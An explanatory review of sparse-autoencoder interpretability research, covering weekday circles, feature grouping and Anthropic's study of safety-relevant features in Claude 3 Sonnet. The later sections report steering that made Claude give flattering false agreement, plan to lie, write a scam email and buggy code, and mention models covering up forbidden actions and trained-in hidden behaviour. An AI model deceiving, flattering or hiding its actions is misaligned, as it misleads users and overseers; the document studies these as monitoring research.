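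*Spokes, not a Ring*, published in October 2026, agrees that late steering is smooth but attributes this to the choice of layer. At layer 28 of 32, the vector is close to the output, so a gradual change in the vector turns fairly directly into a gradual change in the output. The researchers instead steered at layer 2, at the weekday token in sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train." As they moved around the circle in equal steps, the output barely changed near each day and changed quickly in between. The same happened with the arithmetic questions from the study by Wurgaft and colleagues.

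The researchers also measured how much a tiny change to the layer-2 vector alters the layer-28 vector. Earlier research had found that the vectors a model naturally produces tend to lie where such changes have little effect. Around the weekday circle, the effect had seven low points, one at each day. These low regions extended inwards and outwards from the circle, like the spokes of a wheel.

The size of this pattern depends on the model and the direction of the change. For changes along the circle, Llama was 3.7 times as sensitive between the days as at them, Mistral 6.7 times and GPT-2 XL 1.3 times. Averaged over all directions, sensitivity between the days was only 12% higher in Llama and 30% higher in Mistral, with almost no difference in GPT-2 XL. The sensitivity map alone would be weak evidence for seven separate states, so the researchers also looked for anything that might lie in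 the gaps between the days.

### Time of day, uncertainty and ordinary text

Time of day was the most obvious candidate. The researchers gave Llama sentences that combined a clock time with a day, and found that times early in the day moved the vector towards the previous day and late times towards the next one. But the largest shift was 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", produced shifts of similar size. The model did represent the hour, but 99.8% of the variation between hours lay outside the weekday plane.

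Steering supported this. When the researchers moved the weekday halfway towards a neighbouring day in sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", the hour estimated from the model's next-token probabilities changed by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. An equally large push along a direction outside the circle that separates "late" from "early" moved the predicted time 1.1 hours later, and the reverse push moved it 1.8 hours earlier. So the small shifts that Engels and colleagues saw are real, but the model doesn't seem to use them to predict the hour.

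When a sentence was uncertain between two days, as in "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the vector moved inwards along one day's spoke as the wording became more balanced, then switched to the other day's spoke as the wording came to favour that day. It did not move from Monday towards Tuesday, as it might have if points between days represented uncertainty. For days two or three apart, the vectors formed two separate groups. Neighbouring days were too close together for a clean separation.

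Finally, the researchers took 32,799 short excerpts of web text, each ending in a weekday. At first the gaps between days looked well filled, because vectors for the same day were widely scattered. To see why, the researchers replaced the final day in each excerpt with each of the other six. Most of the scatter came from the earlier words, which shifted all seven days together. After they subtracted that common shift, the spread within each day fell from 0.65 to 0.23 times the circle's radius, and the points formed seven clusters with little in between.

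The researchers acknowledge that nobody fully understands what causes the low-sensitivity regions, or whether they reliably mark vectors that a model would naturally produce. They also note that the scores for weekday words explain only part of the seven-peaked pattern, and that sensitivity might be high between the days partly because the fitted curve passes through the wrong places there. Finally, weekdays are discrete, so the result may not carry over to concepts with real intermediate values, such as colours.

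Evidence from several kinds of text, which is stronger than evidence from sensitivity alone, favours seven ordered weekday states over a continuous scale. This somewhat supports the ordinary way of reading an SAE. A dictionary with features labelled "Monday" and "Thursday" omits the order of the days, but it may not be missing any values between them.

### Why word statistics produce a circle

If the gaps between the days are empty and the sum happens elsewhere, it is less clear why the days form a circle. They probably do so because words for nearby times appear in similar contexts. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) found that how often two months appear near each other in text depends mostly on how far apart they are in the year. They proved that this symmetry gives simple word embeddings a circular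 shape.

A word embedding model learns one vector for each word from a table of associations. The association between words i and j is approximately

M_ij = log(P_ij / (P_i P_j))

where P_ij is how often the two words occur together and P_i P_j is how often they would do so by chance. The main directions of variation among the learned vectors come from the table's leading eigenvectors, which are lists of numbers that the table only rescales.

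Four seasons are enough to show how this produces a circle. Give each season an association of 3 with itself, 1 with each neighbouring season and 0 with the opposite one:

| | Winter | Spring | Summer | Autumn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Winter** | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **Spring** | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| **Summer** | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| **Autumn** | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

Each row is the row above it moved one place to the right, so no season is special. The table has four eigenvectors:

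- (1, 1, 1, 1), which the table multiplies by 5. It is the same for every season, so it disappears when one subtracts the average vector.
- (1, 0, −1, 0), which it multiplies by 3. These are the values of a cosine at quarter turns.
- (0, 1, 0, −1), which it also multiplies by 3. These are the values of a sine.
- (1, −1, 1, −1), which it multiplies by 1.

If the cosine is the horizontal coordinate and the sine is the vertical one, winter is at (1, 0), spring at (0, 1), summer at (−1, 0) and autumn at (0, −1). The seasons lie in order around a circle, although the table contains only pairwise associations.

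The same thing happens with twelve months, because months equally far before and after a given month have equal associations with it. For a month at angle θ and two others at an angle δ on either side,

cos(θ − δ) + cos(θ + δ) = 2 cos δ cos θ

so multiplying the table by a cosine wave returns the same wave at a different size. A sine wave works the same way and has the same multiplier. When associations fall off smoothly with distance, the waves that go around once a year get the largest multiplier after the constant, and these are the ones that form the circle.

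The fourth eigenvector in the example raises winter and summer and lowers spring and autumn, which bends the circle into a saddle shape. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, found a bend of this kind in Mistral's weekday and month vectors. In a three-dimensional plot, the loops also rise and fall along the third dimension, which a flat plot hides.

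Their analysis also helps explain GPT-2's circle of twentieth-century years. In three dimensions, the years look more like a bent line. Modell and colleagues ranked the years by their distance from 1900 along the curve, and the ranking almost exactly matched chronological order (rank correlation above 0.99). On a closed circle, 1999 would be close to 1900 and so would rank near the start. Karkada and colleagues' theory predicts an open loop for sequences that don't wrap around, so the apparent circle is probably an open curve seen from an angle that brings its ends together.

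### A circle that survives without its own evidence

Karkada and colleagues tested whether the months form a circle because texts often list them together. They removed every association between two months from a table built from Wikipedia, and the resulting embeddings still placed the months in order around a circle (leaving out "May", which has another common meaning). Many other words are seasonal. For example, "ski" goes with December more than with August, and "beach" goes with August more than with December. These words contain enough information to reconstruct the calendar. A small set of highly seasonal words was enough, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not.

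The proofs don't cover language models, which are more complicated than word embeddings, but the predicted shapes match the models' activation vectors well. The same reasoning applies to other symmetries. In *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026) extend it to musical chords, where it yields the circle of fifths.

A circle with this origin depends on the network having limited space. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* describes a small network that compresses lists of the words present in a passage. When the network had little room, it placed the months around a circle, so that "December" helped it reconstruct "Christmas". As the network got larger, the months moved to perpendicular directions and the circle disappeared.

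Networks trained on modular addition have circles because the clock algorithm needs sines and cosines. Their training examples contain no correlations between numbers that a circle could reflect. The weekday circle in a language model can be explained without the model computing with it, so its shape alone can't show whether the model uses it.

Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks*, found orderly structure that Llama-3.1-8B appears not to use. Their prompts named three months and required a fourth. For example, if one meeting runs from January to March, and another of the same length starts in May, the second ends in July. For each pair of named months, they isolated the part of the last token's activation vector that depended on that pair. All three parts were organised by the gap between the two months. Only the gap between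 January and March matters for the answer, and removing that part around layer 15 sharply reduced accuracy. Removing either of the other two made almost no difference. Control experiments suggested that the pairwise patterns could arise simply from the months occurring together. The pattern for the answer, however, emerged around layer 18 and only when the prompt posed the problem.

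## A scale of scientific uncertainty found by grouping features

Engels and colleagues found the weekday circle by grouping SAE features that point in similar directions. In April 2026, Bhalla and colleagues instead grouped features by when they fire. In Llama-3.1-8B, they recovered several shapes they already knew about and found one they had not looked for, which orders scientific text by measurement error and imprecision.

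### Three ways to hold a curved shape

A circle lies in a plane, so an SAE needs only two or three directions to rebuild every point on it. Bhalla and colleagues say that an SAE *captures* a shape when a small, fixed group of features S does this for the whole shape:

‖x − Σ z_i(x) d_i‖ ≤ ε for every point x on the shape

The sum runs over the features in S, z_i(x) is the strength of feature i, d_i is its direction, and ε is a small error. S can contain at most as many features as the shape has dimensions, counting two for a circle and three for a helix. The same features are active everywhere on the shape, and their strengths give the position on it.

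The alternative is *tiling*, in which different features cover different parts of the shape. In its cleanest form, *shattering*, each patch has its own feature, and moving along the shape switches one feature off and the next one on. In *dilution*, several overlapping features fire at each point, the set changes gradually along the shape, and the SAE uses many more features than the shape requires. Reconstruction can be good in all three cases, so researchers can't tell from a low error which one an SAE has learned.

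The researchers first produced all three on artificial data. They placed 48 shapes, including circles, spheres and Möbius strips, in a 128-dimensional space, added four of them to make each vector, and trained TopK SAEs with 512 features. Capture was best with about four active features per vector. Allowing fewer led to shattering, and many more led to dilution. Nobody knows how many shapes a real activation vector combines, so the result can't be used to set the number of active features for a language model.

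### Five kinds of SAE on Llama

To get known shapes from Llama, the researchers wrote prompts that varied one quantity, such as the temperature outside or the year, and collected the layer 19 activation vectors at the last token. They trained five types of SAE on ordinary text: L1, TopK, matryoshka, JumpReLU (which sets a feature to zero below a learned threshold) and BatchTopK (which limits the number of active features across a batch of vectors instead of in each vector). The dictionaries had 32,768 or 65,536 features.

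For each shape, they then picked features one at a time, always taking the one that explained the most of what was left. If an SAE had captured a circle, two or three features would have been enough to reconstruct it. Averaged over the shapes and SAE types, the reconstruction kept improving well beyond three features, as expected under dilution.

For example, most of the SAEs had features for the last digit of a year, which fired every ten years, and features for the decade. A year like 1987 would activate something for "ends in 7" and something for "the 1980s", so just twenty features, ten for digits and ten for decades, can distinguish a hundred years. The tokenizer may partly explain the ten-year pattern, because Llama 3 splits "1987" into "198" and "7" and the researchers recorded the vector at the last token.

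According to Goodfire's summary of the study, a feature labelled "Cold weather and its effects" fires at one end of the temperature shape, and a feature for extreme heat fires at the other. As with the weekdays, neither label gives the order of the values in between.

### Grouping features by when they fire

To find such groups without naming a concept, Bhalla and colleagues discard the strengths and record only whether each feature is on (s_i = 1) or off (s_i = −1). They then fit a pairwise Ising model, which physicists devised for magnets and neuroscientists later applied to neurons that fire together:

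p(s) ∝ exp( Σ J_ij s_i s_j + Σ h_i s_i )

The first sum runs over pairs of features and the second over single features. The number h_i accounts for how often feature i fires overall. The coupling J_ij is positive if features i and j tend to fire together and negative if they avoid each other. With only two features, it has a simple formula:

J = ¼ ln [ P(both) P(neither) / ( P(only i) P(only j) ) ]

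Suppose each feature fires on 10% of tokens:

- If both fire on 1% of tokens, as chance would predict, J = 0.
- If both fire on 8%, J is about 1.3.
- If both fire on only 0.1%, J is about −0.6.

With many features, J_ij measures the association between features i and j that remains after the model accounts for the others. For example, features for snow and heating bills might often fire together only because both are associated with cold weather. If a cold-weather feature fully explains this, the coupling between the snow and heating-bill features is zero, even though the two are correlated.

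Couplings should be positive between the features of a captured shape, which all fire together, and negative between those of a shattered one, since a feature for freezing weather and a feature for a heatwave rarely fire on the same token. The researchers therefore ignore the sign and treat any strong coupling as evidence that two features belong together. A standard community-detection algorithm divides the features into groups, and the researchers keep those in which a few principal components account for most of the variation.

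For rare features, firing together less often than chance is harder to detect than firing together more often. Two unrelated features that each fire on one token in a thousand would both fire on about one token in a million, so it takes a great deal of text to tell whether a pair fires together less often than that.

### Why cosine similarity can miss a group

Features that together represent a shape can point in different directions. The directions that span a circle, for instance, may be perpendicular. In the years example, the features for a last digit and a decade contribute different information, so there is little reason for their directions to be close.

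Bhalla and colleagues tested this on colours, weekdays and temperature. They took the top three features for each and checked whether five measures of similarity would sort the nine features back into their groups. Ising couplings clearly separated the groups, but cosine similarity and the correlation between strengths did not.

The test was small, with only nine features from three hand-picked concepts, and cosine similarity had been good enough to find weekdays in GPT-2 and Mistral. A much simpler measure, the probability that one feature fires given that another does, did about as well as the Ising model. The result favours grouping features by their firing patterns over grouping them by their directions, but it gives little reason to prefer the Ising model to other methods that use firing patterns.

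### The uncertainty scale

The researchers ran the whole procedure on one BatchTopK SAE with 32,768 features. Features for temperature, colours and political bias formed separate groups. The researchers had already found the shapes of these three concepts using prompts or labelled text, so recovering them was a check on the method. Another group formed a shape they had not identified before. They link it to epistemic uncertainty because position along it tracks how imprecise or error-prone the measurements in a scientific text are.

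The search was about as unguided as the search for circles. Nobody supplied a topic, but the procedure favoured groups with a simple shape, and people chose which groups to interpret and publish.

The concept was already familiar. In *Measuring Sentence-Level and Aspect-Level (Un)certainty in Science Communications*, Pei and Jurgens (2021) had people rate the certainty of scientific findings on a six-point scale. Annotators also marked six aspects of certainty, including certainty about numbers, as in "approximately 250 individuals participated in this study". Anyone could have used these labels to train a probe for numerical imprecision. But nobody had thought to check whether the model arranges scientific text this way, and it was surprising that it does.

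The name "epistemic uncertainty" may also be misleading. Pei and Jurgens found that uncertainty about numbers lowered readers' overall certainty ratings only a little, while uncertainty about whether an effect was real or likely lowered them sharply. A scale of measurement error may therefore have little to do with how doubtful a claim is.

The scale is also different from a model's doubt about its own answers. Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025) searched specifically for that doubt in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*. They took the questions that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered with the most and the least hedging, and subtracted one group's average activation vector from the other's. Adding the resulting direction made the model hedge more, and subtracting it made it hedge less. The same method worked in two other models.

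There is no comparable evidence that Llama uses the scale of measurement error. Bhalla and colleagues steered along the shapes for temperature, age, years, colours and days, all of which they had found by supervised means, but not along the scale of uncertainty. As they moved from cold to hot, for example, the most likely next word changed smoothly through a series from "freezing" to "burning". A suitable test would steer the model's representation of a sentence about a measurement along the scale and check whether the model became more likely to continue with "approximately" or a margin of error.

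Until someone does this, the scale could reflect only which words occur together, as Karkada and colleagues showed for the months. The scale also comes from a single SAE, so it would help to check whether a second one yields the same group.

### Unstable features, weak steering and unreliable groups

Bhalla and colleagues argue that curved shapes explain several disappointing results with SAEs. If a curve can be covered with patches in many equally good ways, two training runs can produce different patches, so their features won't match. If a feature covers one patch, pushing far along its direction takes the activation vector off the curve, which could make steering weak or erratic. A patch may also be hard to label when its meaning depends on the rest of the shape.

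They have some evidence for the first of these. Feature directions matched poorly across different SAEs, but the patterns of activity on inputs from a single known shape matched well. This agrees with the finding by Gerasimov and colleagues that unstable features cover the same regions in different runs. Curvature can't be the whole explanation, though, because Choi and colleagues recovered features poorly from artificial data that contained only straight, independent directions. The account of steering is plausible, but the study doesn't compare steering with one feature against steering along the curve that the feature helps tile.

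The researchers warn that grouping features after training is an unreliable workaround. According to their theory, a group stands out if its couplings are nearly all positive or nearly all negative, but dilution mixes the two. They found dilution in Llama, so the method is weakest on the kind of SAE that people have in practice.

An outside test supports the warning. In *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026) report trying to group features by correlations and Ising-style couplings in their own SAEs for vision models "without great success". They also tested two other grouping methods on artificial data with known shapes. When the shapes occurred independently, the groups explained 60% and 65% of the variance in each shape, compared with 36% for single features. When some shapes tended to occur together, as real concepts often do, the groups explained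 only 41% and 59%, because the methods confused co-occurring shapes with parts of one shape.

### Dictionaries that learn groups directly

*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026) instead builds the groups into the dictionary, using a design called SASA. Its dictionary for GPT-2 small has 4,096 groups of six directions each. For every activation vector, the encoder computes six numbers per group and keeps the 20 groups whose six numbers, taken as a vector, have the greatest length. The numbers in a chosen group can take any value, including negative ones, so a concept can use several directions without taking up more of the 20 groups. A separate penalty discourages the use of unnecessary dimensions within a group.

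They also prove that an L1 penalty discourages compact capture, because it rewards extra directions even when the dictionary already has enough to span a feature. The proof doesn't cover TopK.

Dalili and Mahdavi compared SASA with TopK, BatchTopK and matryoshka SAEs that had the same number of directions and the same training data:

| Measure on GPT-2 small | Best of the three SAEs | SASA |
|---|---|---|
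| First-letter features fully absorbed | 21.4% | 8.7% |
| Average absorption for ten concept families | 46.4% | 23.9% |
| Accuracy in telling members of a family apart | 68.9% | 86.2% |
| Prediction quality kept after reconstruction | 99.7% | 98.7% |
| Score for automated labels | 88.4% | 83.2% |

The families included weekdays, months, colours and animals. To measure how well a classifier could tell members of a family apart, the researchers gave it either one SASA group or up to six SAE features. One group was usually enough to identify the particular day or month, but it was harder to describe in a sentence, and the reconstructions were slightly worse.

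In Mistral 7B, one SASA group holds all twelve months in a ring. When the researchers removed that group's subspace from the activation vector, the probability of a month name where one was expected fell from 86% to 41%. Removing a random subspace made no difference. This shows that the group matters for producing month names, but not that the model uses their order around the ring. A group can also hold more than one concept. One in GPT-2 responds to days, months, years and seasons, each in its own region.

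Several of the researchers behind the Ising method have also started using learned groups. In *Structuring Sparsity* (2026), Fel, Jacobs and colleagues tested three versions of what they call a block-sparse featurizer. On synthetic data made by summing curved shapes, a single group recovered 93 to 97% of a shape's variance, compared with about 53% for an ordinary SAE. A large advantage was to be expected, because the data matched the method's built-in assumption. Their results on real networks come from vision models. In one, a single group covered every orientation of a curve, the case that prompted Anthropic's 2023 toy problem about circles.

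*Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)* (2026) points out that training can still split a concept across groups, even when the dictionary has room to keep it together. Jerpelea and Ananthram saw this on their artificial data, where some shapes were divided between two groups even when there were exactly as many groups as shapes. Each shape was in a single group in at least one of ten training runs, so the division came from training and not from the shape. In real vision models, they found most features spread over several groups and had to disable quite a few at once to see an effect.

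## Deception, sycophancy and code-error features in Claude 3 Sonnet

The base64 features came from a one-layer model, and in early 2024 it was unclear whether SAEs would work on a model that people used. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied them to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. They found features for bugs in code, fawning praise, secrecy and betrayal, and they could change Claude's behaviour by amplifying these features. They warned against concluding from a deception feature that the model deceives people.

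### Three dictionaries for one layer

The team trained its SAEs on the residual stream halfway through the model, where the researchers expected to find abstract concepts. The residual stream is smaller than an MLP layer, so training takes less compute. It also sums the output of every earlier layer, so a concept that several layers build should appear there in one place.

"Scaling Monosemanticity" trained three SAEs with an L1 penalty. A feature was counted as dead if it never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens.

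| Dictionary width | Dead features | Features left, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 12 million |

In all three dictionaries, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activation vectors. Templeton and colleagues thought they were probably orders of magnitude short of finding every feature. Finding them all, in every layer, with their methods would have taken more computing power than training Claude 3 Sonnet.

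Features split in the wider dictionaries, as they had in the one-layer model. One San Francisco feature in the narrowest dictionary became two in the next and eleven in the widest. The wider dictionaries also had a group of earthquake features with no nearby counterpart in the narrowest one.

The SAEs were trained on ordinary text, without images or conversations in the format Claude uses with its users. Many features still worked on both. The Golden Gate Bridge feature was the most active feature, on average, on the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in languages including Chinese, Russian and Greek. It also fired on pictures of the bridge. A feature for backdoors, which are hidden ways into a program, fired on pictures of hidden cameras and of jewellery with a USB drive concealed inside. Because the features carried over from text to images, the researchers were optimistic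 that SAE features might also work on other unfamiliar inputs. But they chose the pictures by hand, so these examples don't show how often the features fire on unrelated pictures.

### A feature for errors in code

Templeton and colleagues looked for sophisticated features in programming text because code correctness is fairly precise. One prompt was a short Python session defining a function that adds two numbers, "left" and "right". The function misspells the second name as "rihgt", so it fails when called. A feature in the narrowest dictionary fired at the misspelling.

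The researchers concluded that one feature in Claude 3 Sonnet represents a broad variety of errors in code, though they suspect other features cover other kinds. The feature fired on the same bug in Python, C and Scheme, so it is not specific to Python. It also does not simply detect typos, since it did not fire on an English sentence telling someone to "turn rihgt" but did fire on a division by zero and on a request to repeat a message −1 times, neither of which contains a typo. It also fired on code that writes to a null pointer and code that asserts 1 equals 2.

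The range of programming languages was unusual, because other code features found in Claude 3 Sonnet carried over from Python to similar languages such as Java, but not to more distant ones such as Haskell.

To test whether the feature affects the output, the team steered the model by setting the feature to a new strength at every token and adding only the resulting change to the original activation vector. They give the new strength as a multiple of the highest they had recorded for the feature. If that maximum is 8 and the feature is inactive on a token, "5×" adds 40 units along the feature's direction.

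| Code in the prompt | Feature strength | What Claude wrote next |
|---|---|---|
| A correct function, asked to add 1 and 2 | 3× | An error message |
| The function with the misspelling | −5× | 3, as if there were no bug |
| The same, with an extra Python prompt at the end | −5× | The function again, spelled correctly |

Without steering, Claude predicted the right error message for the misspelled function. With steering, it invented an error message for the correct function, falsely stating that Python cannot add one integer to another. So steering made Claude continue as though the code had a fault, rather than notice a subtle one. The third result surprised the researchers most, but they call it delicate because it depended on the details of the prompt.

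A related feature fires on the names of functions that perform addition, even when a function does so only by calling another one. With this feature at 5×, Claude said that a function multiplying 1 by 2 would output 3, and explained that the function returns the sum of its inputs. Both features can change what Claude says a program does, but the evidence consists of individual examples rather than success rates over many programs.

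### Sycophantic praise

Sycophancy in a chatbot means flattering users or agreeing with them when they are wrong. The texts that most strongly activated the sycophantic praise feature were mostly dialogue. In one, somebody toasts Nero as the greatest and most popular emperor. In another, a servant tells his master that the master's wisdom is unquestionable, and in a third, somebody calls a ruler "your Czarness".

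In the steering test, a user claimed to have invented the saying "Stop and smell the roses" and asked for Claude's opinion. Claude normally replied that the idiom dates back to at least the 1800s. With the feature at 5×, Claude accepted the claim, praised the user's "unparalleled eloquence" and called the user "an unmatched genius".

The steered answer contains flattery and false agreement that the saying is new, whereas the texts that activate the feature are mainly about flattery. The feature may cover both, or the false agreement could follow from the praise, since it is hard to congratulate someone on a new saying while pointing out that it isn't new.

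### Secrecy, and a word Claude could not forget

The secrecy feature activates on a wide range of texts. The texts that activate it most strongly include a remark about black-ops teams, a warning that blood must flow "only in the shadows", a suggestion that someone could have helped a synagogue under a pseudonym, and a comment about secret court orders. Only some of these involve wrongdoing, and none is obviously about lying.

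The researchers set this feature to 5× and let Claude reason in a scratchpad before answering. Claude then planned to lie to the user and keep a secret. The lie went beyond the feature's label, since keeping a secret doesn't require lying. The test shows that strongly activating the feature can produce a deceptive plan. It doesn't show that Claude forms such plans without this intervention.

They also studied a false statement Claude makes without steering. When a user asks Claude to forget a word, it says it has done so, although a transformer can't forget something still in the text it reads. The team found a feature for internal conflicts and dilemmas among those active just before the reply. It fires on phrases such as "I am so torn" and on a commenter's mixed feelings about a court case. Setting it to twice its recorded maximum made Claude reveal the word and explain that it cannot really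 forget. Turning up a feature for openness and honesty also produced a truthful answer.

The researchers write that they might not have predicted the conflict feature's involvement, which makes it a better example of an unanticipated finding than the secrecy feature. It represents a familiar concept that appeared in a surprising place. The feature was already active at its ordinary strength when Claude gave the false answer, but the steering test shows what happens at a much higher strength. Setting the feature to zero would help show whether its ordinary activity contributes to the false answer.

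Whether the original reply was deception is also debatable. People often say "OK, I've forgotten it" when asked to forget something, and Claude may have given the usual answer without representing it as a lie.

### How the researchers located the features

The researchers could inspect only a few of their millions of features. To find the safety-relevant ones, they mostly used prompts written for the purpose. They had four main methods:

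1. Give the model a prompt about a concept and list the features that fire most strongly on a chosen token.
2. Use several prompts about the concept and keep the features that fire on all of them, often excluding any that also fire on contrasting prompts. Claude sometimes wrote the prompts, for example about AIs pretending to be good.
3. Look at features whose directions are close to that of a feature already found.
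4. Rank features by their estimated effect on the model's choice between two next words.

The fourth method, attribution, avoids rerunning the model for each feature. If g is the gradient of the difference between the two words' logits, meaning how fast the difference changes as the activation vector moves in each direction, the estimate for feature i is

attribution_i = z_i (d_i · g)

where z_i is the feature's strength and d_i is its direction. A feature scores highly if it is active and its direction favours one word over the other.

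Automated labels made all these methods faster, because the researchers could skim descriptions of the candidates. The amount of guidance varied:

| Feature | How the researchers came to it |
|---|---|
| Insecure code | A classifier trained on labelled examples of secure and vulnerable code |
| Harmful activities in general | Attribution for the word "cannot" in a refusal to explain how to make methamphetamine |
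| Secrecy, sycophantic praise | Example texts chosen for the concept |
| Code errors | Looking at features active on programming text |
| Internal conflict | Inspecting the features active before a false answer |
| Famous people, countries | Browsing and general surveys of the dictionary |

The search for insecure code differed from an ordinary targeted search only in using SAE features instead of raw activation vectors. At 5×, the insecure-code feature made Claude write a C program that reserves one byte too few for its text and never releases the memory. Templeton and colleagues could quickly find seven features, including those for secrecy, sycophantic praise and code errors, using one or two examples of what they wanted and of what they didn't. In an informal comparison using such examples, they could steer with all seven features, but with only two of the seven directions they computed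 from the examples alone.

Finding a feature this way is evidence that the dictionary covers the concept, but it is unsurprising that the model has the concept. The dictionary has about 12 million live features, so a search for almost any common theme in human writing is likely to find one close to it. Less common themes are less likely to have their own feature.

A feature's label also affects how alarming it seems. The paper's main text calls one feature "Treacherous turns", a term in AI safety for an AI that behaves well until it is powerful enough to misbehave. The feature's strongest examples are about a company that changes its terms after an acquisition, platforms that add advertising once they dominate a market, and a prosecutor who might not keep a promise. The appendix describes the same feature as "People exposing their true goals after a triggering event", which fits these texts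 better. The appendix's list of features for deception and social manipulation also includes one for text that expresses an opinion.

Searching for the most active features can miss those that most affect the model's answer. For a prompt about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, the features with the largest effect on the answer "Sacramento" included those for California and the Los Angeles Lakers, which ranked 97th and 70th by average activity on the prompt. Across two such prompts, a feature's activity correlated at 0.12 with the effect of switching it off, compared with about 0.81 for attribution. The most active deception-related feature on a prompt may therefore have little effect on what the model says next.

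Some of the researchers' prompts revealed features for concepts they had not set out to find. They asked Claude questions about itself, such as how it was feeling, and excluded features that also fired on a question about the weather. The strongest remaining features included ones for insincerely answering "I'm fine", ghosts and souls, being trapped, AI becoming self-aware and threatening humanity, and fictional characters who realise they are in a story.

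### Representing deception and deceiving

The researchers point out ordinary explanations for why a feature for dangerous AI fires when Claude talks about itself. Claude might use it when explaining that its training is meant to make it harmless, and it might use features for emotions when telling a user that it has no emotions.

The same reasoning applies to deception. Templeton and colleagues distinguish between knowing about lies, being capable of lying, and actually lying. Claude's training text contains many stories of betrayal, flattery and killer robots, and a model has to represent these things to predict how such stories continue. It also needs some concept of a lie to recognise a scam or answer a question about *Othello*. The researchers therefore did not think the existence of deception features should surprise anyone or change anyone's view of how dangerous models are.

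If deceptive and honest models are equally likely to contain a deception feature, finding one doesn't change the probability that a model deceives its users. An estimate of 10% would stay at 10%. Only evidence that differs between the two kinds of model can change the estimate, such as whether the feature is active when the model gives a user false information and inactive when it is honest.

Steering produces the behaviour and not just the representation, but it does not close the gap between them, because the researchers usually needed strengths outside the range they had observed in ordinary text. They suspect this is because they changed one feature at a time, whereas related features normally fire together. At 20×, a feature for hatred and slurs made Claude alternate between racist abuse and condemning itself for it. The researchers describe this as forcing the model to do something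 its training had taught it to resist. Claude normally refused a request for an email asking someone to send money, but with a scam-email feature at 10× it wrote one asking for a million dollars. These tests show only that Claude *can* produce such text, and people had already used cleverly worded prompts to bypass models' safety training and get similar text.

The more promising argument for the features' importance is that they might help with monitoring. Researchers could find them with a few prompts, and some responded both to abstract discussion of a problem and to actual instances of it. The security vulnerability feature, for example, fired on both vulnerable code and text about vulnerabilities. If deception features generalise in this way, an SAE trained on ordinary writing about deception might help detect when a model is being deceptive.

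A warning system for deception would need a feature that fires reliably when deception is present, and the study didhave evidence of that. For four simple features, including the Golden Gate Bridge, the researchers had another Claude model rate how well about 1,000 activating texts per feature matched the label. The strongest activations matched well. These ratings test whether the concept is present when the feature fires. The researchers had more difficulty measuring how reliably a feature fires when the concept is present. They acknowledged that messy feature splitting might mislead them, but had seen no evidence of it in their results. Later in 2024, Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, so a deception feature that doesn't fire is weak evidence of honesty.

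Templeton and colleagues say plainly that their work "does not show that any features are *actually* useful for safety". They wanted further research to establish when the features are active, and listed several cases to study:

- when Claude refers to itself, or answers questions about its goals
- when a user gets around its safety training
- when it gives advice on weapons of mass destruction, and whether suppressing certain features would reliably prevent this
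- when developers have deliberately trained a model to hide bad behaviour until a trigger appears

They also asked whether features could reveal that further training had made a model more likely to misbehave, a question later studies tried to answer by comparing models before and after training. They thought a satisfactory account would probably have to explain how the safety-relevant features interact with the rest of the model's computation.

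### What the laboratories did next

Other large laboratories were also scaling up SAEs in 2024. OpenAI trained a dictionary for GPT-4. At Google DeepMind, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) trained Gemma Scope, a collection of SAEs covering every layer of two Gemma 2 models. They released it publicly because few researchers outside industry could afford to train such a collection.

DeepMind became less enthusiastic about SAEs within about a year. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested whether SAEs helped detect harmful intent in users' prompts when those prompts differed from the training examples, and found that ordinary linear probes did better. Partly because of this result, the team gave basic SAE research a lower priority. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a broader change at DeepMind, from trying to reverse-engineer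 whole networks to working on specific safety problems where the team can measure its progress.

Anthropic's team has moved in a similar direction. Lindsey, who led the steering experiments on Claude 3 Sonnet, gives two main safety reasons for the team's change of priorities in December 2026. The first is that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so their output may reveal less about what they are doing. The second is that models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take, and investigators want to know what was happening inside the models at the time. The 2024 study left a similar question open, but the team now asks it about particular incidents.

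The team also has newer tools for this, including the Jacobian lens, which uses a single linear map instead of an SAE's dictionary to read out the concepts a model represents at a given layer. In October 2026, Anthropic described an improved version that more reliably finds the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning.

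## Features that changed during training in GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5

Templeton and colleagues found most of the safety-relevant features in Claude 3 Sonnet by writing prompts about concepts they already had in mind. Another way to pick a few features out of millions is model diffing, which compares a model before and after further training. Researchers run the same texts through both versions, rank the features by how much their activity changed, and examine the ones that changed most. OpenAI used this method to study why GPT-4o began giving malicious responses after training on bad advice, and Anthropic used it to examine Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release.

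### Comparing two versions of a model

The score for feature i is

Δ_i = (average z_i after training) − (average z_i before training)

where z_i is the feature's strength and the average runs over all the tokens in the chosen texts. Both versions have to go through the same SAE, because two SAEs trained separately may share less than half their features. This works only if the further training leaves the activation vectors similar enough for one dictionary to fit both. It also shows only changes in features the dictionary already has, so it would miss a concept that the model learned from scratch during the further training.

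Researchers can look for changed features without naming a concept, but they still have to choose the texts used for the comparison. Many features also change simply because of the subject of the training data. A model that has just learned to write bad legal advice, for example, will have more active legal features. One remedy is to train a second copy on good legal advice and compare the two copies, so that changes due to the subject cancel out.

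### How narrow training spreads

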